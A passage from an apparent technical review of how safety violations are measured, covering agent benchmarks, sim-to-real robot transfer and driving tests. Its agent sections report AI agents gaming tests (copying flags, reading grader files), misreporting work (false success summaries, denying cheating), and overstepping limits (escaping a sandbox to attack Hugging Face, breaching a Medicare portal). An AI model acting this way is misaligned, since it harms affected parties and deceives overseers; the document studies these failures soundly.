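Long gaps between observations cause similar problems, and here too an override can be safer than a penalty. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the controller decides how long to wait before its next observation. On a simulated quadrotor, the best saved controller trained with a Lagrangian penalty still had a violation rate of 35.4 per cent, while a controller with a run-time override had no violations, by construction. On a simulated pendulum, the final penalty-trained controllers had an average violation rate of 43 per cent with a standard deviation of 49 points, so some runs must have failed almost completely while others were nearly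 safe. Both approaches used the same check of the predicted next state, so the comparison depends on that check being reliable.

Some studies of delay do not separate safety from reward. *How to Brake?* (2025) trained emergency-braking policies for cars that receive warnings from other vehicles, and found higher rewards with short message delays than with long ones. Long delays leave less time to brake and lead to more severe collisions, but the paper has no separate cost and budget, so its results can't establish at which delays a policy would still count as safe.

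*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* recommends combining a policy that accounts for delays with a safety filter such as a shield. It also suggests limiting total cost, which helps with violations that happen late but not with violations that are reported late. If a car receives its images half a second late and hits a cyclist, the simulator still records the collision in the step when it happens, so the learner's total cost stays correct.

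## Software-agent benchmarks: inspecting the system or reading the transcript

Language-model agents do office and programming work by running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending messages through ordinary software. Researchers test them in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of that software, where an evaluator can inspect every file and database row, much as a physics simulator gives access to every position. To decide whether an agent did harm, researchers can use a state check, which inspects what the agent changed, or a transcript judge, a person or another language model that reads the record of the agent's messages and actions.

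The state check is the closest equivalent to Safety Gym's cost rule. Operators of deployed agents rely much more on transcripts, so a benchmark that applies both methods to the same runs can show how much the verdict depends on how violations are labeled.

### From task to verdict

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) has 356 tasks, built from 80 hand-made ones by using a language model to write variations. Each task runs in a container, a self-contained package with its own files, instructions and scoring script. The agent has a command line, a Python interpreter, a browser, a chat tool and local copies of websites such as GitLab, a code-hosting service. Simulated colleagues and customers send it messages, and some of them want it to do harm. When the agent stops, the script checks the files, databases and websites and returns 1 if it finds the unsafe outcome and 0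 otherwise. In one task, a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code repository public, which a script can detect by checking a single setting. Several models made the repository public.

A deleted record shows what a state check can add. Suppose an agent must remove duplicates from a 1,200-row customer table. The test designer has planted 14 duplicates and put the other 1,186 rows on a protected list. The agent treats two rows as duplicates if the name and postcode match, and it deletes 15 rows. The extra row belonged to a man who lives with his son of the same name. The agent reports that it removed every duplicate and left all other customers untouched.

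If $S_0$ is the set of rows before the run, $S_T$ the set afterwards and $P$ the protected list, the run is unsafe when

$$(S_0\setminus S_T)\cap P\neq\varnothing$$

The set of deleted rows, $S_0\setminus S_T$, contains 15 rows, one of which is in $P$, so the script returns 1. The transcript contains a sensible-looking command, the database's reply that it deleted 15 rows, and a confident report. A judge wouldn't see anything wrong without knowing that there were only 14 duplicates.

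The script is exact only about the rule it implements. It would miss a protected row that the agent overwrote instead of deleting, unless the designer also had it compare the rows' contents. It would also miss a row that the agent deleted and then restored, because it checks only the final state, whereas Safety Gym checks every step.

A confident report can also mislead a person. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. When peralice skimmed the runs that the graders had marked as cheating, the model's account of its work seemed honest, so peralice suspected a bug in the graders. Closer inspection showed that the graders were right. The model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference materially changed what the solution did.

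### ToolEmu and AgentDojo

Earlier benchmarks tended to rely on one method. ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, had no real system to inspect because a language model imitated the tools. If the agent ordered a bank transfer, the model wrote a plausible reply from the bank. Another model then read the transcript and judged whether the agent had behaved safely. Testing agents with dangerous tools this way took little effort, but the record of failures was less reliable. Human reviewers judged that only 68.8 per cent of the failures ToolEmu identified could really happen.

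AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses state checks instead. Its agents handle email, banking and travel bookings in simulated applications, and some of the text they read contains instructions planted by an attacker. Ordinary code then checks the state of the applications, for example whether money went to the attacker's account. This also avoids a weakness of model judges, which might follow the planted instructions when they read the transcript.

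### Both methods on the same runs

OpenAgentSafety supplements its scripts with a transcript judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The judge reads the agent's reasoning and actions and assigns one of four labels: safe, unsafe and completed, unsafe but incomplete, or failure. A failure means the agent got stuck before encountering anything dangerous, for instance because it couldn't log in to a website. Vijayvargiya and colleagues exclude these failures, which make up between 35 and 49 per cent of runs, and calculate both unsafe rates from the rest.

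They also report how often the judge called a run safe when the script had found harm. Together, the published percentages are enough to work out the counts behind them:

| Agent | Runs at risk | Unsafe according to judge | Unsafe according to state check | Unsafe according to either | Harms found by state check that the judge called safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 214 | 49% | 49% | 64% | 32 of 105 |
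| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 207 | 51% | 33% | 60% | 19 of 68 |
| GPT-5 | 232 | 53% | 52% | 66% | 32 of 121 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 188 | 62% | 32% | 69% | 13 of 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 180 | 63% | 33% | 69% | 12 of 59 |
| GPT-4o | 193 | 66% | 33% | 72% | 11 of 63 |
| o3-mini | 198 | 73% | 32% | 79% | 13 of 64 |

Matching totals can be misleading. The judge and the script each flagged 105 of Claude Sonnet 4's runs, but they had only 73 of those runs in common. Across all seven agents, they agreed on 855 of 1,412 runs, or 61 per cent.

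Vijayvargiya and colleagues count as disagreements only the runs in which the judge overlooked harm that the script found, and they call these rare. There were 132, which is 9 per cent of all runs but 24 per cent of the harms the scripts found. Many involved passwords and other credentials. In one, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a program's code. A script can search the code for the key, but a judge reading the transcript may mistake the change for ordinary programming.

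In another 425 runs, the judge reported unsafe behaviour and the script found nothing. These are not necessarily false alarms, because the judge also flags failed attempts and offensive content, which the scripts can't reliably detect. Comparing the judge with the scripts therefore can't provide the judge's false-alarm rate.

The choice of method also changes which agents look safest. The judge rated both Claude models and GPT-5 significantly safer than the other four agents, a result Vijayvargiya and colleagues emphasise. In the state check, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did the most harm, and the other five agents were practically tied. This is probably because more capable agents complete harmful actions that weaker ones attempt but fail to finish. Completed harm is what matters to a company that has lost its files, but attempts may better predict what an agent will do once it becomes more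 capable.

Uneven detection could also explain part of the reversal. The judge missed 30 per cent of the harms that the scripts found for Claude Sonnet 4 but 17 per cent for GPT-4o, which makes Claude Sonnet 4 look safer by comparison. The difference may be partly chance, because the counts are small and many tasks are variations of one another.

### Checking the judge against people

To test the judge, two experts labelled a random sample of GPT-4o's runs. They agreed with each other 94 per cent of the time. The sample was meant to contain 100 runs, but the published percentages fit a total of 92:

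| Labeler | Unsafe | Safe | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 66 | 7 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33 | 20 | 39 |
| Specialised judge | 75 | 17 | no such label |

GPT-4.1 flagged half as many runs as the experts, so its detection rate was at most 50 per cent. It tended to miss agents that used their tools to carry out an unsafe request without ever agreeing to it in words. It also misclassified login problems and tool errors as failures. Of the 73 runs that reached a dangerous point according to the experts, it labelled 20 as failures, and the benchmark excludes such runs from the unsafe rate. The experts found only seven safe runs, so the sample provides little information about how often the judge flags safe behaviour as unsafe.

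The specialised judge, a smaller model trained to assess agent safety, looks better on totals alone. But 16 of its 75 flags were on runs where the experts judged that the agent never reached the danger. In the total, these false alarms partly offset the unsafe runs it missed.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that their unsafe rates are conservative lower bounds. That is fair for GPT-4o, but the experts labeled no other agent's runs. Applying GPT-4o's detection rate to the other six could make the comparison between agents worse, as Fiedler found when correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates. The experts' labels also tested the judges but not the scripts. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable script often takes several rounds of revision, because agents find unsafe routes its designer did not foresee.

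### Harm outside the checked state

In many hacking tests, the automatic check looks only for a flag, a hidden string that the agent is supposed to obtain by breaking into a system. An agent that copies the flag from a published solution also passes, but a person who reads the transcript can see that it was copied.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 such tasks with three different prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others read the flag from the evaluation's own files. For individual models, the automatic check overstated the success rate by up to five times.

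Earlier audits had found far less cheating. The US standards agency NIST reported it in 0.3 per cent of the logs from one hacking benchmark, and another group reported it in 3.4 per cent of successful runs. Kouremetis describes the new figure as the ground truth and an order of magnitude worse. But NIST's figure is a share of all logs, not just successful runs. Measured that way, the new figure is about 15 per cent, still roughly fifty times NIST's. Some of the increase may be real, because the audits did not cover the same set of models. But auditing is also a form of labeling, and the result depends on how thoroughly the auditors look.

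Whether judges detect a violation also depends on which part of the transcript they read. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking tasks, and that all of them cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same tests, says GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with cheating attempts in 67 of 475 runs. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case either. A judge therefore needs the record of commands and their results as well as the agent's explanations.

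One of the institute's runs set off a security alert. A configuration error had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems. This did no damage. A script that compared files inside the sandbox would probably have found nothing wrong, because the forbidden act took place outside it.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more serious case that followed the same pattern. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a benchmark called ExploitGym left a sandbox that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. A state check inside the sandbox cannot cover another company's servers.

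*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can detect automatically, by checking the system's state, when an agent takes one. Efroni regards both human inspection and model judges as potentially unreliable. This method should give a dependable count of how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but detecting any other shortcut still requires a transcript reader or a designer who anticipated it.

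### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The security company Gray Swan published a much larger comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios belong to 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5.

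The tracker's front page defines the score but doesn't specify whether a script, a model or a person decided that a run counted as cheating. Faisal's examples suggest that the test could use more than one method. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team still needed and finished without filing a report. A script could detect both the deletion and the missing report. But the test also counts it as cheating when an agent reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, which is harder to reduce to a list of forbidden changes.

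Even without knowing the labeling method, we can judge whether its errors could explain the differences between models. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated equally often and there were no false alarms, the labeler's detection rate would have to be almost 80 times as high for Flash as for Astra. That is hard to believe, so the difference is probably real. The difference between Astra and Fable 5.2 is less certain, since a detection rate five times as high for Fable 5.2 would explain it.

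Astra's low score also means that false alarms can't account for more than 0.8 per cent of its runs, but it doesn't limit how much cheating the labeler could have missed. If the labeler detected only a fifth of Astra's cheating, the true rate would be about 4 per cent.

The choice of scenarios can matter as much as the labeler. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are tied in Gray Swan's results, but on a separate benchmark that peralice helped to run, Fable 5.2 cheated in roughly 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent. That benchmark's environments are designed to tempt a model into cheating, and neither score predicts how often a customer's agent will cheat at work.

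### What the operator of a deployed agent can see

The operator of a deployed agent may have a full transcript but rarely has the other things a benchmark relies on. Nobody has written down everything the agent must leave alone, and there may be no copy of the system from before the agent started. If the agent uses someone else's website or server, the operator can't inspect the result.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstated success in about 2 per cent of them. One agent had to update a set of integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. It deleted one test that it couldn't convert. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but told the user in its summary that it had converted the tests. Someone who read the whole transcript could find the deletion,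 but a user who read only the summary would probably miss it. In a benchmark, a script could have detected the deletion by comparing the list of tests before and after the session.

If a labeler flagged 2 per cent of sessions and had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about half the flags would be wrong. An operator could have people check every flagged session, but they would not find the cases the labeler missed.

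A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how long it can take for harm on someone else's system to enter the record. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament:

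| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |

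The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach only nine days after the email. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*, reported the government's anger at the delay. The longest part of that delay came before OpenAI had any internal record of the breach. Because the breach was reported late, a count of June's incidents made at the end of July would have missed it.

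OpenAI had a transcript of its agent's actions but could not inspect the server, while Services Australia had access to the server but not the transcript. According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. Reading a file does not change its contents, so even a complete comparison of the server's files before and after the breach might have revealed only the test file. Access logs might have shown more, but in the released timeline the agency's investigation begins with OpenAI's email.

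OpenAI wrote that its own review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or personal information, or deleted data. Information Age reports that OpenAI discovered the breach through a retrospective search of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". No team of people can read that many transcripts, so software must have done most of the sorting. Even with a false-alarm rate of one in a million, it would have produced at least a thousand false flags for every billion runs. A stricter filter would reduce that number but could miss more real breaches.

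## The same controller tested in simulation and on physical hardware

A sandbox can run the same software an agent will use at work, but a simulated robot only approximates a physical one. To check whether a controller that meets a safety constraint in simulation also meets it on hardware, researchers run it in both settings and apply the same cost rule. Errors in measuring the hardware cost make this comparison less reliable.

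### Domain randomisation

Designers usually train a policy with domain randomisation before moving it to hardware. They don't know the exact floor friction or motor strength, so they train in many copies of the simulator with different settings and hope that reality lies among them. In a constrained problem, the policy must keep its average cost across the copies within the budget.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show why domain randomisation can fail. Suppose one state brings both a reward and a cost at every step, and the policy can choose between two actions that may lead there. In every simulator, the first action reaches that state 55 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. The real figures are 60 and 55 per cent, and the cost budget allows 55 per cent. Domain randomisation picks the first action, which earns more and exactly meets the budget in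 simulation, but exceeds it in reality. Each simulator is off by only 5 percentage points, but they all err in the same direction, so averaging over more of them doesn't help.

### From a bound to a penalty

The bound that As and colleagues prove limits how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one. If $\xi$ stands for the settings of one simulator, and $C_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's expected discounted cost in it, then

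$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[C_\xi(\pi)\right]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[D_\xi(s,a)\right]$$

The first term is the average simulated cost, which the designer can compute. The second term averages $D_\xi(s,a)$, the distance between the next states the simulator predicts and those that would really follow, over the situations the policy visits in simulation. The constant $L$ limits how much the future cost can change when the state shifts by one unit, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

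Suppose a shift of one metre can change the future cost by at most 5, and the simulators' predictions of the robot's position are off by an average of 2 centimetres per step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the second term is 0.9, so a simulated cost of 4 guarantees a real cost of at most 4.9. With $\gamma=0.99$, the term grows to 9.9 and the guarantee is much less useful.

Nobody can calculate the second term from simulation alone, because $D_\xi$ compares the simulator with reality. SPiDR, the training method, replaces it with the disagreement among simulators. At each step, it asks $n$ simulators with different settings to predict the next state and adds up the variances of their predictions over all components of the state. This sum is $v(s,a)$, and the policy then trains on the penalised cost

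$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$$

For example, if four simulators predict that a car in a gentle turn will drift sideways by 10, 10, 11 and 11 centimetres, the variance is 0.25. In a fast turn, where tyre grip matters more, they might predict 10, 14, 18 and 22 centimetres, for a variance of 20. The penalty is therefore 80 times as large in the fast turn, even if no simulator predicts a collision, so the policy learns to slow down where the simulators are least reliable.

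If the penalty is always at least as large as the mismatch term, a policy that meets the budget on the penalised cost also meets it in reality. It is hard to know whether the penalty is large enough, because simulators that share an error agree with one another, as they did about the two actions above, so their disagreement doesn't reveal the error. The proof assumes that reality is close to the average simulator and that the predictions always vary a little. A suitable $\lambda$ then exists, but its size depends on the unknown mismatch.

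Real data can reduce the mismatch instead. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) gives a bound of similar form for a policy that estimates the real dynamics from observations. The policy's real cost is at most the budget plus a constant times the expected error in that estimate, so any excess over the budget disappears as the estimate becomes accurate.

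### The race car and the four-legged robot

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and then ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. The appendices describe how they obtained the real costs:

| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Kinetic energy while touching an obstacle, plus 1 for each step outside the arena | 1 for each step in which any joint goes beyond 75 per cent of its limit |
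| Measurement | Motion-capture cameras around the arena | The robot's own joint sensors |
| Real trials | 5 | 10 |

On both machines, ordinary domain randomisation met the constraint in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on hardware, while SPiDR met it in both. Meeting the constraint did not reduce performance much. The domain-randomised car often overshot its target, so it earned less reward than the slower SPiDR car. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved to hardware. The Go1 result held when As and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO instead of their usual learning algorithm.

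The robot's joint angles are measured more reliably than the car's speed. As and colleagues chose joint limits as the constraint partly because the robot's sensors measure joint angles accurately and directly. For the car, a filter estimates speed from positions supplied by cameras. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so if the filter underestimated a collision's speed by 10 per cent, the recorded cost would be 19 per cent too low. An error of that size could matter for a policy close to the budget, but is unlikely to explain violations as large as those under domain randomisation.

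As and colleagues also used hardware measurements to choose $\lambda$. Their recommended procedure starts on the real system with a large value, then lowers it until the measured cost is close to the budget. On the car, they tried values from 45 to 65 and found that 45 satisfied the constraint. They argue that a large enough starting value makes even the first deployment safe, and that later trials only improve performance. This is fair, but a designer who doesn't know how wrong the simulator is can't know what value is large enough. If the hardware record missed part of the cost, the procedure would lower $\lambda$ too far and leave the true cost over budget.

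A simpler remedy is to train with a tighter budget. As and colleagues tried this with budgets as low as zero, and the cost on the real car fell but stayed above the limit. The solver couldn't find a zero-cost policy even in simulation. A tighter budget also imposes the same extra caution everywhere, even where the simulator is accurate.

The SPiDR paper also tests transfer between two simulators, one for training and a different one as a stand-in for reality. Costs are exact in both, so any difference comes from the dynamics rather than the measurement. On all six tasks, SPiDR stayed within budget and domain randomisation failed. In the simulated race-car task, widening the range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomisation safe, because the training simulator left out tyre forces and no throttle setting can make up for that.

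### A result that transferred almost exactly

A controller that is safe in simulation can stay safe on hardware. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 trials of a wheeled Jackal robot in a laboratory that matched the simulated layout. The policy had been trained to limit its costs in the worst cases as well as on average. Its safety rate was 99.1 per cent in simulation and 99.2 per cent on hardware, but its navigation success rate fell from 98.3 to 90.0 per cent, apparently because of sensor noise and slow actuators.

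Five hundred trials provide far more evidence than ten, but the match between the simulated and physical results is less precise than it looks. If the safety rate counts trials, 99.2 per cent means four unsafe trials out of 500, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true unsafe rate runs from about 0.2 to 2 per cent. If the laboratory had overlooked four more unsafe trials, the real unsafe rate would be 1.6 per cent, nearly twice the simulated one.

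### Testing a policy before it runs

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee covers the training procedure, not the particular policy being deployed. Their method, Dejavu, checks each new policy against recordings of an older, safe policy already running in the real environment. It gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often.

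Suppose a warehouse robot's old policy takes a short cut in 20 per cent of runs and the new one would take it in 40 per cent. In 100 recorded runs, the old policy took the short cut 20 times and committed five violations, all on the short cut. Each violation gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, so the new policy's estimated violation rate is 10 per cent. Dejavu adds a statistical margin to this estimate and approves the new policy only if the resulting upper bound is within the violation limit.

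An operator may repeat this test for every software update, and an unsafe policy has some chance of passing each time. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed total risk among the tests. In the simplest version, with a total of 5 per cent, the first test is allotted 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the third 0.42 per cent, and the sum never exceeds 5 per cent no matter how many tests follow. The guarantee holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because a poor simulator only increases the amount of real data needed.

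This removes the reality gap from the guarantee but leaves the measurement gap. The proof assumes that the recordings contain the true costs. If the recorder misses a violation on the short cut, the recorded cost is zero, and doubling it has no effect. Dejavu could then approve a policy because that policy more often goes where the old recordings missed the most violations.

### Four ways to test a small driverless car

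When a controller fails on hardware after passing in simulation, the fault may lie in the simulated sensors or in the simulated motion. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated the two with a small car on indoor tracks. They tested it in four ways:

- **Software-in-the-loop:** The car and everything it senses are simulated.
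- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** The real car drives, but its software receives simulated camera images or distance readings.
- **Mixed reality:** The real car drives with its real sensors, and a program inserts virtual obstacles into their output.
- **Real execution:** The car, sensors and obstacles are all physical.

The car ran two driving systems. The end-to-end system used a neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The modular one detected obstacles with LiDAR, which measures distances with light, and then planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The counts of failed runs were:

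| Course and driving system | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
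| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In 29 runs per setting, the car failed five times in pure simulation and seven times in reality, but simulation did not reproduce any of the real failures. The simulated and real counts matched only in the three rows with no failures. Mixed reality matched the real count in all six rows, and its collisions on the hard course happened at the same obstacle as the real ones.

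Some of that agreement is luck. If a car fails half the time, two batches of eight runs will have the same number of failures only about 20 per cent of the time. The modular system's zero failures in simulation against four in reality are weaker evidence than they appear, because if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8 per cent of the time. The end-to-end system's five-against-zero reversal is much harder to attribute to chance.

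The pattern suggests that the differences came from the sensors. The end-to-end network was trained on real camera images, and it failed on the hard course whenever it received simulated ones, even when it was driving the real car. To check the modular system, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed its LiDAR and gave the planner the true obstacle positions. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded.

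The simulated motion was also inaccurate. Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30 per cent too far, and its left turns were much too tight. These errors mattered less in complete runs, probably because the driving software keeps correcting the car's course as long as it has the obstacles' positions.

The gap may be narrower for a full-size car in a commercial simulator, because this study used a small car, simple tracks and simulator images that were not fully realistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems in that setting, though of a different size.

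### False confidence and false alarms

Lambertenghi and Stocco also contributed to a wider literature review, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), which searched 4,195 publications and analysed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving. In the review's terms, a simulator creates false confidence when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm when the system fails only in simulation. A false alarm in this sense comes from a faulty simulation, not from a labeler's mistake.

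Both errors occurred with the small car. If a driving system passes a course only when none of its runs fails, the six rows of the table give these verdicts:

| | Passed in reality | Failed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 3 | 2 (false confidence) |
| Failed in simulation | 1 (false alarm) | 0 |

False confidence is usually the more serious error, because it leaves a dangerous fault undiscovered, while a false alarm wastes engineers' time on a fault that doesn't exist. The review recommends that researchers publish this kind of table for paired tests and report the two errors separately, because an overall agreement rate wouldn't show which error a simulator tends to make. The hardware results also need to be recorded reliably, since a case of false confidence would be counted as agreement if the real failure were missed.

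Few studies provide such evidence. Of the 235, 179 (76 per cent) try to reduce the gap, mostly by making traffic or sensor data more realistic. But more realistic images may not change what the car does. A small timing error, however, can turn a pass into a failure if the car is already braking at the last moment. To show that an improvement matters for safety, a study has to trace its effects from the sensor data through the car's behaviour to the test result. Only 61 studies report metrics from more than one of four categories (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes), and only three cover all four.

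The review doesn't count the studies that compare safety verdicts across simulation and reality, but its tables allow a rough estimate. Thirty-four studies report a safety outcome, such as collisions or time to collision. Eighteen of these also compare simulation directly with reality, and seven of the 18 used a physical vehicle, one of them a small-scale model. Those seven are 3 per cent of the 235 studies reviewed. The true number could be lower, because some of the seven may have compared something other than the safety outcome. It could also be higher, because the classification can miss relevant work. The four-way comparison above appears to be among the 235 studies but not among the 34, even though it counts crashes and lane departures in both settings. Even if the true number is twice the estimate, very few studies have tested whether a simulated safety verdict holds on a real vehicle.

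### Few trials, mild hazards and instrumented rooms

Paired tests are best at measuring frequent violations. The Go1 can exceed a joint limit many times in one trial, so ten trials can give a reasonable estimate of its average cost, but they provide little information about rare accidents. If a policy has no accidents, the 95 per cent upper bound on its accident rate is 45 per cent per trial after five trials and still 26 per cent after ten. An accident that happens once in a thousand trials has only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in ten. Estimating the crash rate of an automated vehicle therefore requires other methods.

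The hazards are also mild, to avoid destroying the robot or injuring a bystander. The Go1 test counts joints that come near their limits, well before the legs collide. The Jackal's danger threshold is half a metre from an obstacle. These are sensible warning signs, but a policy that transfers well on near misses may still behave differently in an emergency, when it brakes or steers at the machine's limits. Mixed reality partly solves this problem, since a real car can safely drive into a virtual pedestrian. Whether results from such tests on a small car carry over to full-size vehicles is still unknown.

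Under a budget on expected total cost, one severe crash can count the same as many light touches. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the largest cost in an episode, and they require the limit to hold under the worst dynamics within a set distance of the simulator's. They also prove that the usual Lagrangian approach can miss the best policy under such a limit. A peak limit is harder to check on hardware. Missing one of 25 equal violations lowers the measured total by 4 per cent, but missing the worst violation can turn a failed peak-cost test into a pass.

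The test sites record far more than most deployed systems could. Four motion-capture cameras tracked the small driverless car 100 times a second, with an average error of 0.4 millimetres in a calibration test. A car on an ordinary street has mainly its own sensors. The modular system failed because its LiDAR detected obstacles too late, so a safety log that relied on the same LiDAR could miss many of the close calls that the cameras would record. The Go1, however, can keep counting joint-limit violations after deployment because its joint sensors are built into the robot.

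Engineers could also use an instrumented site to calibrate a deployed system's safety log. They could drive the car around the track with the log running, then check how many of the violations the cameras recorded also appear in the log. As with staged violations, the resulting detection rate might not hold elsewhere.

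## Estimating crash rates of automated vehicles from simulation

### Required test mileage

Ten or even five hundred trials reveal little about a car that may drive hundreds of thousands of miles between crashes. Developers could simply drive more test miles on public roads, but for deaths the mileage is out of reach. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety agency, estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. If a fleet of automated cars has no deaths at all, the number of miles it needs to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below this level is

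$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\left(1-1.10\times10^{-8}\right)}\approx 272\text{ million}$$

This is the earlier bound for a clean record with the detection rate set to one, which is a fair assumption for deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

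If the fleet does have deaths, researchers would have to observe about 96 of them to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. A fleet that was 20 per cent safer than human drivers would have to drive roughly 5 billion miles before the difference became statistically significant. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a software update can also make the old evidence obsolete.

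Ordinary crashes are easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would show a lower rate. But a developer wants to know the crash rate before the car drives on public roads, which requires a simulator.

### Oversampling dangerous encounters

Almost every mile in a simulator that imitates normal traffic is uneventful, which is the same problem as testing on the road. Rare-event simulation makes dangerous encounters much more common, then corrects for the increase using importance sampling.

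Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the automated car crashes in 20 per cent of those cases. The true crash rate is then 2 per million encounters. If the simulator makes the cut-in happen in one of every ten encounters, 1,000 encounters will include about 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes. Each crash gets a weight equal to the cut-in's natural probability divided by its simulated probability, which is 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. The weighted total is 0.002 crashes in 1,000 encounters, or 2 per million, the same as the true rate.

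For a whole drive, the weight is the product of such ratios over all the steps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, write the estimate as

$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i\,A_i,\qquad W_i=\prod_{k}\frac{P(u_k\mid s_k)}{q(u_k\mid s_k)}$$

Here $A_i$ is 1 if drive $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, $s_k$ is the traffic situation at step $k$, and $u_k$ is what the surrounding vehicles do at that step. $P$ is the probability of that behaviour in natural driving, and $q$ is the probability the simulator used.

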